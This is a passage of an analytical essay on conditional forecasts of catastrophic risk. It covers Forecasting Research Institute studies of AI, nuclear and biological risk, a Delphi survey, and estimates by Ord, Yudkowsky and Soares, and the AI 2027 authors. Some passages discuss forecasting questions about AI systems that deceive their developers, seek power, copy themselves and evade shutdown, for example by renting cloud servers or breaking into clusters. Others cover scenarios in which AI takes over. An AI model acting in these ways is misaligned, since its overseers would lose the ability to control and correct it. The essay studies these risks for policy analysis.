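The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. Their questions for 2050 and beyond averaged 5.9% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions (p = .043). This limits how useful the method can be to a government that has to act soon. If the worried experts are right, we won't know whether some of the most informative events will happen until decades after the decisions they bear on.

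The events also give overlapping information about the risk of extinction. Seven superforecasters estimated that risk for all 16 combinations of four events from the table: mass deaths, people shut out of ordinary life, power-seeking and feasible pathogens. The group's estimate was 10.7 times its baseline if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. Multiplying the four separate relative risks would give more than 1,400 times the baseline. The group's estimate for all four events is probably so much lower because each event makes the others less surprising, and because a few extreme answers had inflated the separate averages.

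By the time of that survey, in early 2024, the group's average probability of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since July 2023, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or working through the scenarios may explain this. The increase is larger than the average effect superforecasters had assigned to all but two of the events they rated, so something other than the chosen indicators was affecting their views.

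It's hard to know how far these patterns would extend to other people. FRI found its experts through recommendations from its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 it interviewed put the probability of extinction above 10%, while the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament said 3%. Nearly all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters who rated the questions were sceptical, so we can't tell from the study whether the groups preferred different questions because of their training or because of their existing views about AI.

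With that caution, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may pay too much attention to new AI capabilities and investment. Fifteen of the 21 experts named alignment problems as warning signs, and questions about alignment or actual harm made up a larger share of the new set than of the questions on the forecasting sites. The superforecasters' ratings only partly support this suggestion, because their second most informative question for 2030 was about revenue from deep learning, a measure of commercial growth.

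### Which events would narrow the disagreement

An event can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. In April and May 2023, FRI ran the project that Karger described in his interview. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the 11 worried participants a median of 31. The ultimate question was broader than in the tree study because it covered a collapse from which humanity would not recover, as well as extinction.

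Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups. The participants read about the subject, debated online and held video calls in pairs, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

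Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), to find events that would bring the groups together. It starts from how much each of two people would gain on the logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other person were right. The gains measure their disagreement, D, and VOD is the amount by which they can expect it to shrink once they know whether C has happened:

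VOD = D(now) − [P(C) D(if C happens) + P(not C) D(if C does not happen)]

The weights reflect both people's views of how likely C is. The result is positive if learning whether C happened would bring them closer on average, and negative if it would drive them apart. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They therefore disagree almost entirely about whether AI will transform the economy by then, and finding out would give 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

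No real question came close to that. The participants and FRI's staff thought of about 250 possible events, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. The best question for narrowing the gap was the one Karger mentioned, which asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar independent group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. If years of further progress passed without such a finding, the worried participants would become somewhat less worried.

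The effect is so small for a mathematical reason. A forecaster's overall probability is the weighted average of her probabilities on each branch, so a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%. Most sceptics would therefore have to consider any event that could persuade them unlikely.

The groups also disagreed about timing in a way that events before 2030 could not settle. The median participant in the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the groups considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, their probability estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

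For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction caused by AI reached 5%. The worried group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a change of mind among trusted peers would probably mean they had learned something surprising. This is plausible, but these questions don't identify what the surprising event would be, so they are little help to anyone deciding what to monitor.

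After their peers' opinions, the worried group most wanted to know about a war between major powers, METR's finding and a theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in whether an AI would intentionally swing an election. Six questions would not have changed the median estimate in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are released.

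A question about an important subject may score low because of its wording. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with very different aims would all come to seek resources and resist shutdown. But a question about published demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero, partly because participants thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce or hard to judge.

### Why a warning sign is not a policy

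Most events in the trees are warning signs that a government would observe, and only a few are measures it could adopt. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events to have any causal effect on the risk. A warning sign can even reduce the danger it reveals, if people respond to it.

A reader of the tree study's online summary asked why the experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI had shut people out of ordinary life, even though such a shock might lead governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a few experts had answered and that they may not have expected this particular shock to produce a useful response. It added that the worried group in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, thought "escalating warning shots" that killed many people or caused great damage would lower the risk of catastrophe.

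However, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating warning shots twice in that project and got opposite results. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if the warning shots happened and 23% if they did not. In a more carefully written version, with about an hour for each answer, the estimates were 17% and 23%. The longer exercise is probably the better guide to what the participants believed. Snap judgements may therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong, and the tree study used them to discard most of its questions.

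Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything an event would tell them about the world, not just what it would cause. The participants' forecasts therefore don't show whether the event itself would be good or bad. Forecasts conditional on a policy have the same problem.

A policy can be a node in a tree. For example, one of the 75 questions was about an intergovernmental body, with the United States and China as members, that promotes standards for AI development. But VOI is a poor measure of whether a policy is worth adopting, because it gives little weight to unlikely events. A minister who could get a treaty signed that would halve a 2% risk of extinction would care mainly about that reduction. If the treaty had only a 5% chance of being signed, however, it would have about 0.17% of the maximum VOI, compared with 4.7% for the event in the earlier example, and an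 interviewee who followed the 10% rule would not have proposed it at all.

Rosenberg and colleagues partly address this by listing "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower the estimate, however unlikely they are. A green flag is closer to what a minister needs, but it could still be a lucky event that nobody can bring about. To compare policies, researchers have to ask forecasters about them directly.

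### What would count as the event happening

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened the extinction question, four indicators and the matching conditional forecasts to the public on Metaculus. The four indicators in the superforecasters' tree have deadlines in 2030 or 2050, so none can have failed yet, but any could come true early.

Some of the criteria are easier to meet than the short titles suggest. The power-seeking question resolves as true if developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it has, for example, engaged in hacking on its own or taken steps to evade their control, even if nobody is harmed. Another question, about deceptive behaviour by 2030, resolves as true if a leading AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The superforecasters gave this a 32% chance and said it would, on average, more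 than triple their estimate of extinction risk. The experts gave it a 66% chance and expected it to raise their estimate by only about a tenth.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who think AI is dangerous may picture an alarming event when they read a question, while sceptics may expect one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. On the deception question, the sceptics expected to change their views more than the other group did. If a minor incident met the criteria, they might reasonably refuse to make that change, and their conditional forecast would be a poor guide to their reaction.

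The METR question has the same weakness. A reader of the project's summary asked what it means for an AI to avoid being deactivated "in the wild". It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting whenever one copy is shut down, or breaking into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second would be far harder. A forecaster could reasonably give the two feats different probabilities and draw different conclusions from them.

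McCaslin and colleagues propose to return to their participants after the 2030 questions resolve, ask for new estimates of extinction risk and compare them with the ones the trees predicted. This would test whether people change their minds as they said they would, long before anyone knows whether their estimates of extinction risk were accurate.

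## What do expert panels forecast under different policies?

Policy-relative forecasts are easier to ask for when the policies already have names and advocates, as they do in nuclear security. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the FRI study of nuclear risk mentioned earlier. The study defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Its participants were 41 superforecasters and 110 experts, who each had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. In the first of two surveys, from March to May 2024, participants estimated the risk of a catastrophe and considered how various events would change it. In the second, from June to August, 109 experts and 39 superforecasters considered policies. The median participant spent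 nine hours in total on the two surveys.

The median expert put the risk at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

### Six policies against nuclear war

Every participant in the second survey considered the same six policies. A crisis communications network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure line for calls between two or more of them. In a failsafe review, each of those states would examine its own systems for ways a false alarm, a technical fault or a human error could lead to a launch. A third policy would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The remaining three were a ban on nuclear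 tests, a treaty to stop making material for nuclear weapons, and an end to the American president's power to order a launch alone.

Participants also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy if they had three years to decide. They then estimated this again, assuming a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting the policy adopted. The table gives the group medians.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption, without and with funding | Superforecasters: chance of adoption, without and with funding |
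|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Test ban ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| President's sole authority removed | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty on weapons material signed | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
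| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The cuts are relative to each person's own forecast, so a 25% cut is a relative risk of 0.75. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause. For example, if the United States and Russia signed an arms control agreement, a forecaster could lower her estimate because there would be fewer weapons to fire, but not because the signing showed that the two governments were getting on better.

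In the first survey, which had no such restriction, participants said how their forecasts would change if they knew that an event was going to happen, whatever the reason. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. That estimate includes everything the fighting would indicate about relations between the two countries. The 25% for the communications network should reflect only the network's effect, if people can set aside what they would infer from its adoption.

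About one expert in twelve and one superforecaster in nine expected more risk if the president lost sole authority over a launch. They thought the United States might respond too slowly in a crisis and its threats would be less credible. The median doesn't show this disagreement, which matters to a government worried about making things worse.

The choice of policies also shaped the results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards reducing nuclear arsenals, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals deter war. They also had very few participants from eastern Europe or eastern Asia. This shortage probably affects the forecasts of adoption more than the estimates of the policies' effects, because whether all nuclear-armed states join a communications network depends heavily on Russia, China and North Korea.

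### Different levels, similar effects

Like Ruth and Ines, the experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the level of danger than about the proportion of it that the policies would remove. The experts' median estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters', but the median expert thought all six policies together would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster thought 42%.

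One possible reason is that the two judgements draw on different knowledge. To estimate the effect of a crisis line, a forecaster needs a view of what share of nuclear wars would begin with a misunderstanding, but doesn't need to know how likely a nuclear war is. Alternatively, "about half" may just be a natural answer to a question about a large and unfamiliar package.

The two groups agreed less about single policies. The experts expected a cut in risk about three times as large as the superforecasters did from the limits on AI and from the treaty on weapons material, and twice as large from failsafe reviews. If the six policies worked independently, multiplying the experts' relative risks for each one would give a total cut of 65%. They answered 50%, which suggests they expected some overlap. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 36%, less than the 42% they expected. They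 may have thought the policies would reinforce one another, but the difference could also come from combining medians.

Forecasts also varied far more within each group than between the two medians. The middle half of the experts expected cuts of 31% to 80% from the full package, and the middle half of the superforecasters expected cuts of 24% to 75%. Experts with longer careers tended to expect less from the policies. Forecasts did not clearly differ between participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile and those who thought it was robust.

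Still, both groups favoured the same two policies. Participants ranked the six policies and three region-specific ones by where they would like the $500 million to go. The communications network was in the top three for 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters, and failsafe reviews were for 61% and 62%, respectively. A government with a fixed budget for reducing nuclear risk could act on this ranking without deciding whether the risk is 5% or 1%.

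The size of the budget depends on the absolute reduction in risk. The median expert thought the full package would reduce risk by two percentage points, while the median superforecaster thought it would reduce risk by 0.3 points.

### What $500 million would buy

The adoption forecasts make it possible to estimate what a donor would achieve by paying for a campaign. The calculation has three parts:

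reduction in risk = baseline risk × relative cut from the policy × added chance of adoption

For the communications network, the experts' median estimates are a 5% risk and a 25% reduction in that risk if the network is adopted, so adoption would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points. The money raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, from 15% to 25%. On average, the campaign would therefore lower the risk by 0.10 × 1.25, or about 0.125 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one catastrophe in about 800 attempts.

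The superforecasters' medians give 1% × 15% × 8 points, or 0.012 percentage points, about a tenth of the experts' figure. Their lower baseline risk accounts for a factor of five, and the rest comes from their smaller estimates of the network's effect and of what the money would do.

These results are rough because multiplying the median risk by the median cut does not necessarily give the median reduction. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and expect a policy to cut it by 40%, 5% and 25% respectively. The median risk is 5% and the median cut is 25%, which again gives 1.25 points. But the experts expect reductions of 0.4, 0.25 and 5 points, with a median of 0.4.

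The same thing happened in the nuclear study. When Williams and colleagues calculated each participant's absolute reduction in risk, the experts' median for the communications network was 0.85 points, compared with the 1.25 points implied by the separate medians. For the test ban it was 0.05 points, a tenth of what the separate medians imply, partly because 39% of the experts thought the ban would have no effect. Similarly, the two medians in the funding forecasts imply that the chance of the network's adoption would rise by a factor of about 1.7, but the median of the experts' individual factors was 1.4. If we use 0.85 points and a factor of 1.4, the campaign would lower the risk by only about 0.05 points.

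Even the ranking of the policies can depend on the method. With separate medians, funding failsafe reviews would reduce risk by 0.15 points, more than the communications network would. The median absolute reductions are 0.075 points for the reviews and 0.085 for the network, putting the network ahead. It would be better to multiply each participant's own answers before summarising the results.

A summary would still have to use either the average or the median. The median expert thought that the network would remove 0.85 points of risk, a quarter thought that it would remove at least 4.4, and nobody thought that it would increase the risk, so the average reduction must be at least 1.3 points. The average is the right choice for a donor who wants to give every expert's opinion equal weight in an expected value, but one who suspects that the highest estimates are mistakes has a reason to prefer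 the median.

Participants also estimated each policy's effect as if work on it began at once, but they allowed three extra years when estimating its chance of adoption. A policy that starts later has less time to prevent a war before 2045, so multiplying the two estimates slightly overstates its benefit.

Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war may come from preventing the very worst wars. A simple calculation would count a reduction of 0.125 percentage points in the risk of 10 million deaths as 12,500 lives saved on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about $400,000 per life. Their question doesn't distinguish a war that kills 10 million people from one that kills a billion, so a policy that mainly prevented limited wars could look better on this question than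 one that prevented rarer but far larger wars.

### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

FRI's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 experts about safeguards in a world where AI has already become more dangerous. The experts included academics from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

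Participants considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability. In one, AI matched the best team of virologists, and the median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and generalists answered much as the experts did.

The forecasts about safeguards assumed a different capability, in which non-experts could synthesize live influenza virus. Participants considered a case in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to do this, and the 50% case described earlier. In the 50% case, the safeguards cut the median expert's estimate by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The study's abstract gives only the 1.5% and the 0.4%. Those two forecasts assume different capabilities, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards.

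The benefit of the safeguards depends on whether the capability arrives. If it does, they remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. If AI adds nothing to the baseline of 0.3%, they can't remove more than 0.3 points. Much of the law's cost would be the same in both cases. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever help amateurs make viruses could accept every number in the study and still vote against the safeguards.

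The forecasts also concern a package. FRI's list of main findings describes it as the screening of orders for genetic material plus measures against jailbreaking, but the longer account by the Forecasting Research Institute adds that developers would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, with closed weights. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and remove its safeguards.)

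This addition makes the package much more controversial. Screening DNA orders affects a small industry and its customers, while a rule against releasing the weights of advanced models would affect everyone who builds on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government cannot justify this kind of restriction with a speculative probability. If screening provides most of the package's benefit, a government could get most of that benefit without the rule, but if most of it comes from the rule, screening alone would help much less than the forecast suggests. A forecast for the package doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, so a government considering only one of them would need a forecast for that measure.

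### Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations

The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers a much wider range of AI risks, but its policy condition is less specific. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of their peers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

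For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for pragmatic mitigations, under which organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The catastrophic level included harms defined by the thresholds for deaths and losses given earlier, and comparably grave harms that are harder to measure, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

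Under business as usual, experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities, a category that includes deception and the ability to design weapons. With mitigations, that chance fell to 12%. The chance fell from 21% to 12% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, from 18% to 11% for AI concentrating power in a few hands, and from 17% to 9% for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. These figures are means, so each fall equals the mean of the falls that individual experts expected.

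Among these risks, competition between AI developers or states had the largest relative fall, from 16.6% to 7%. It would be strange to base a policy on this result, because competition is one of the main reasons companies might not adopt safeguards, as some of the experts commented. The second scenario assumes that companies and governments have made the effort anyway, so it assumes away part of the problem.

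The wording is also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence experts without meaning much to them. They concede that different experts may have imagined different sets of policies. One might have pictured mandatory safety tests and another liability law, and the average combines their forecasts, so a minister who reads that mitigations would cut a risk by nine points doesn't know which mitigations to propose.

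The forecasts also can't show that the effort would be worth its cost, because the scenario assumes that it is cost-effective. The survey did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. The forecasts are more useful for comparing risks. Saeri and colleagues found that five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: the first three mentioned above, environmental harm, and unemployment and inequality. Experts attributed much of this to forces such as economies of scale and the advantages of owning the best models, which safety features in a model would not change. A government could reasonably conclude that it should look beyond technical safeguards for those risks.

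Comparisons with FRI's panels need care because the threshold for a catastrophe is much lower here, and because the experts were specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. Some had also put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel may therefore have been more worried than other experts. Such a bias would raise the estimates in both scenarios, but would probably have less effect on the proportion by which they fall from one scenario to the other.

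### When the condition is the speed of AI

Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, contains newer forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they are conditional on the pace of AI progress rather than on policy. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to imagine slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

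| Global catastrophe caused by AI by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Respondents on both sides of the debate attributed the increase partly to the fact that governments and society would have less time to adapt.

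The slow scenario in the last row describes what AI can do in 2030, whatever the cause. Progress might be slow because current methods stopped working, because investors lost interest, or because governments imposed limits that some developers evaded. These causes could leave the world with quite different risks after 2030, and the forecasters were not asked to choose among them. Their forecasts therefore don't support the claim that slowing AI down would remove eight percentage points of risk.

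The same survey did ask about one government action, restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would do this by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The superforecasters also gave a 50% chance by 2030. These forecasts do not estimate what such a restriction would achieve.

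Whether a forecast about a policy counts as correct can depend on how the policy is defined. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count, because the models had already been released. Most people would see the order as a government restricting AI, and a forecaster who had predicted "a restriction" in the ordinary sense would have been right.

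Wave 9 also suggests that experts and superforecasters disagree less about AI when the harm is smaller. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For extinction, FRI has repeatedly found that superforecasters give far lower probabilities than experts do. Because the two groups already roughly agree on how likely the smaller accidents are, a policy aimed at them may not need agreement about its effects to make up for disagreement about the risk.

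### What a policymaker can take from each format

The four studies answer different questions, so a policymaker who uses the wrong one may draw a conclusion that its forecasts cannot support.

| Study | What forecasters assumed | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk, 2024 | Six named policies, singly and together | Which of these policies should we fund first? |
| Biological risk, 2025 | A dangerous AI capability, with and without a package of safeguards | What should we have ready if this capability arrives? |
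| Delphi study, 2026 | Current practice, or unspecified cost-effective efforts | Which AI risks would remain high even if we made an effort? |
| Expert panel, Wave 9, 2026 | Slow or rapid AI progress | How much more dangerous would rapid progress be? |

The estimated effects are surprisingly similar across the first three, even though the dangers, policy packages and forecasters differ. The nuclear policies halve the estimated risk, the biological safeguards cut it by about two-thirds, and the pragmatic mitigations cut the AI risks mentioned above by roughly 40% to 60%. Perhaps serious efforts do tend to remove about half of a danger. Or forecasters may be expressing a general feeling that such efforts would help a lot without solving the problem, in which case we could learn little about the policies themselves from their agreement.

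The nuclear study offers some evidence against the second explanation. The experts' median forecasts of how much each single policy would cut the risk ranged from 9% to 25%, and participants' written reasons referred to how each policy would work. For instance, those who expected little from failsafe reviews argued that the reviews mainly address accidents, which they considered a small part of the risk. Forecasts for single, named policies are therefore more informative than forecasts for a package, even though the package's forecast reduction is larger.

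For AI, a government would want forecasts that specify both the policy and the speed of progress. If a rule requiring independent safety tests cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth at any speed of progress, then on the Wave 9 figures for 2100 it would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk if progress is slow and two points if progress is rapid. But the rule might work less well when progress is rapid, because testers would have less time to learn what to look for. A panel would have to estimate the risk four times, with and without the rule at each speed, to judge whether the rule would still remove more risk when progress is rapid.

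FRI has begun asking language models to forecast questions about AI policy, and publishes the preliminary results with its AIRO dashboard. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study in which experts would judge how well individual safeguards would work and how practical they are. The nuclear survey also included a question about how much funding a campaign for a policy would raise the chance of its adoption, which could easily be adapted to AI. The answers matter most to donors and campaigners, because they can influence the law only by changing the odds that a government will act.

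## How do AI researchers state risks that depend on what is done?

Individual researchers also make conditional estimates outside panels and questionnaires, and the conditions they choose affect who can use the estimates. "A verified deal between the United States and China" specifies which governments would have to act, unlike "a greater effort by humanity", which nobody in particular can bring about.

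### Ord's estimates with and without a greater effort

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, counting all causes. He defined such a catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could be extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. He explained in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that the figure already allows for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risk. If "we carry on mostly ignoring these risks", he said, the chance is about one in three.

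In Ord's analogy, humanity is heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. It will probably remove one in time, and it could remove both if it really tried. Ord's one in six estimate is therefore an average over different levels of effort, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. He suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, because it is roughly the difference in risk between ignoring the dangers and making every effort to reduce them.

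Ord kept one in six as his main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that concern about the risks stays at its present level or keeps growing at its present rate, and the two would lead to quite different levels of effort by the end of a century. An all-things-considered probability avoids this problem, but he acknowledged that it requires forecasters to guess whether people will follow their advice.

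Ord expected people to respond partly because he thought near misses would show them how powerful AI and engineered pathogens had become. His lower figure therefore depends on warnings coming early enough and on people heeding them. If the first serious accident were itself the catastrophe, his higher figure of one in three would be the better estimate.

These figures support spending more on reducing existential risk, but they don't show who should spend it or on what. Ord's estimate for AI is a little more specific. He put the risk from "unaligned" AI at one in ten, which he broke down into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. He did not say what the 20% would be under business as usual.

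The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions what Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI covers. It might include only catastrophes caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals, or also those caused by systems that obey a power-hungry owner. The difference matters for policy because research on making AI obedient could prevent the first kind of catastrophe but not the second.

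Ord says each estimate in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, and the essay suggests that the uncertainty is even larger. Even a factor of three is more than the factor of two between his estimates with and without the expected response. The comparison still has some value, because if Ord exaggerated the danger in general, both estimates would be too high, and he could still be right that the response would halve the risk.

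### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. "It" is superintelligence, and the book limits the claim to AI built with methods and understanding similar to today's. In the notation used earlier, they claim that P(U|C) is close to 1, where C is the event that somebody builds such an AI. Ord answered nearly the same question with 20%, although he allowed for better methods and for outcomes less final than death.

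The title doesn't give an overall probability of doom. Someone who accepts it completely could have a p(doom) of 10% or 90%, depending on how likely she thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence in this way. The title also doesn't state the risk if nobody does, but the recommended action is clearly to make sure that nobody builds it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional says that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, so avoiding that outcome requires every group to fail or stop, which is hard to achieve. Suppose that five groups each have an independent 50% chance of building it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one group gives up, the chance falls only to 94%. A treaty that halved every group's chance would lower it to 76%. A company that accepts the book's argument can therefore do little by stopping alone, and even a fairly effective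 treaty leaves most of the risk in place. The conditional supports a ban that governments can enforce on every developer.

If careful and careless developers would both kill everyone, a milder rule, such as a mandatory safety test, helps only if it stops them from building the AI or delays them until they have much better methods. A forecaster who accepted Ord's 20% could expect the same test to reduce the risk even if development continued.

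### The two endings of AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story with two endings. The endings split when a small committee of company leaders and American officials must decide whether to keep relying on an AI that may be deceiving them. In the "race" ending, they keep relying on it, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they bring AI under control, but a few people gain power that nobody else can take back.

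*AI 2027* does not attach a probability to either ending, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely the committee is to slow down and how often a slowdown would turn out as well as the one in the story. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls the race ending the only realistic one. It describes the slowdown as an exercise in hope that depends on several "wildly optimistic miracles". On that reading, the slowdown ending shows one way to survive, not what would usually happen if the committee slowed down.

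A story has an advantage over a bare number because it identifies who makes the decision and what they know at the time. But every added detail makes that exact sequence of events less likely. An official who wants to know the risk under a slowdown would need an estimate that covers all the ways a slowdown might go, including those in which it fails.

Whether the slowdown ending counts as a catastrophe also depends on the ultimate question. A forecaster who asks only about extinction would count it as a success. An irreversible concentration of power could also be a catastrophe by Ord's definition.

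### Plan A and its probabilities

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, and the announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have companies disclose everything about their AI research except the model weights, so outsiders could check their work.

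Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan for the 80,000 Hours podcast later that month, and the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) includes the probabilities that *AI 2027* lacked. The group gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do. He thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

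We can combine these figures into a rough overall risk with the law of total probability, assuming that "more likely than not" means 50% and that current conditions continue unless governments adopt the plan. If the chance of adoption is 5%, the overall risk is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 48%. If the chance of adoption is 20%, the overall risk is 43%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of adoption lowers the risk by 3.5 points. These totals are not Kokotajlo's own estimates. They are only illustrative, because governments might adopt some other plan, and an AI that turns on people might not cause a total catastrophe.

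Lawfare, introducing another interview with Kokotajlo, notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Such a change would alter his overall probability but not the 15%, so a government considering the plan need not wait for him to settle on how likely adoption is.

Rodriguez and Cox also explain why the plan might be feasible. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The deal would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

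A legislator cannot bring about all of this alone. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so he expects American regulation to slow them too. He also supports smaller measures, such as chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. But the 15% is for the whole plan, so the legislator can't use it to judge what any of these measures would achieve if the deal with China never followed.

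In a 2025 post on Plans A to D, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at several levels of political will and effort. Political will is an unusual condition because most people who would use the estimates can't choose it. A company's safety team cannot make governments sign a treaty, but it can prepare for the level of support it expects to have. A campaigner can compare neighbouring levels to see how much a modest increase in political will would reduce the risk. Estimates for only Plan A and current conditions would not show this because the two are too far apart.

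### How a slowdown could raise the risk

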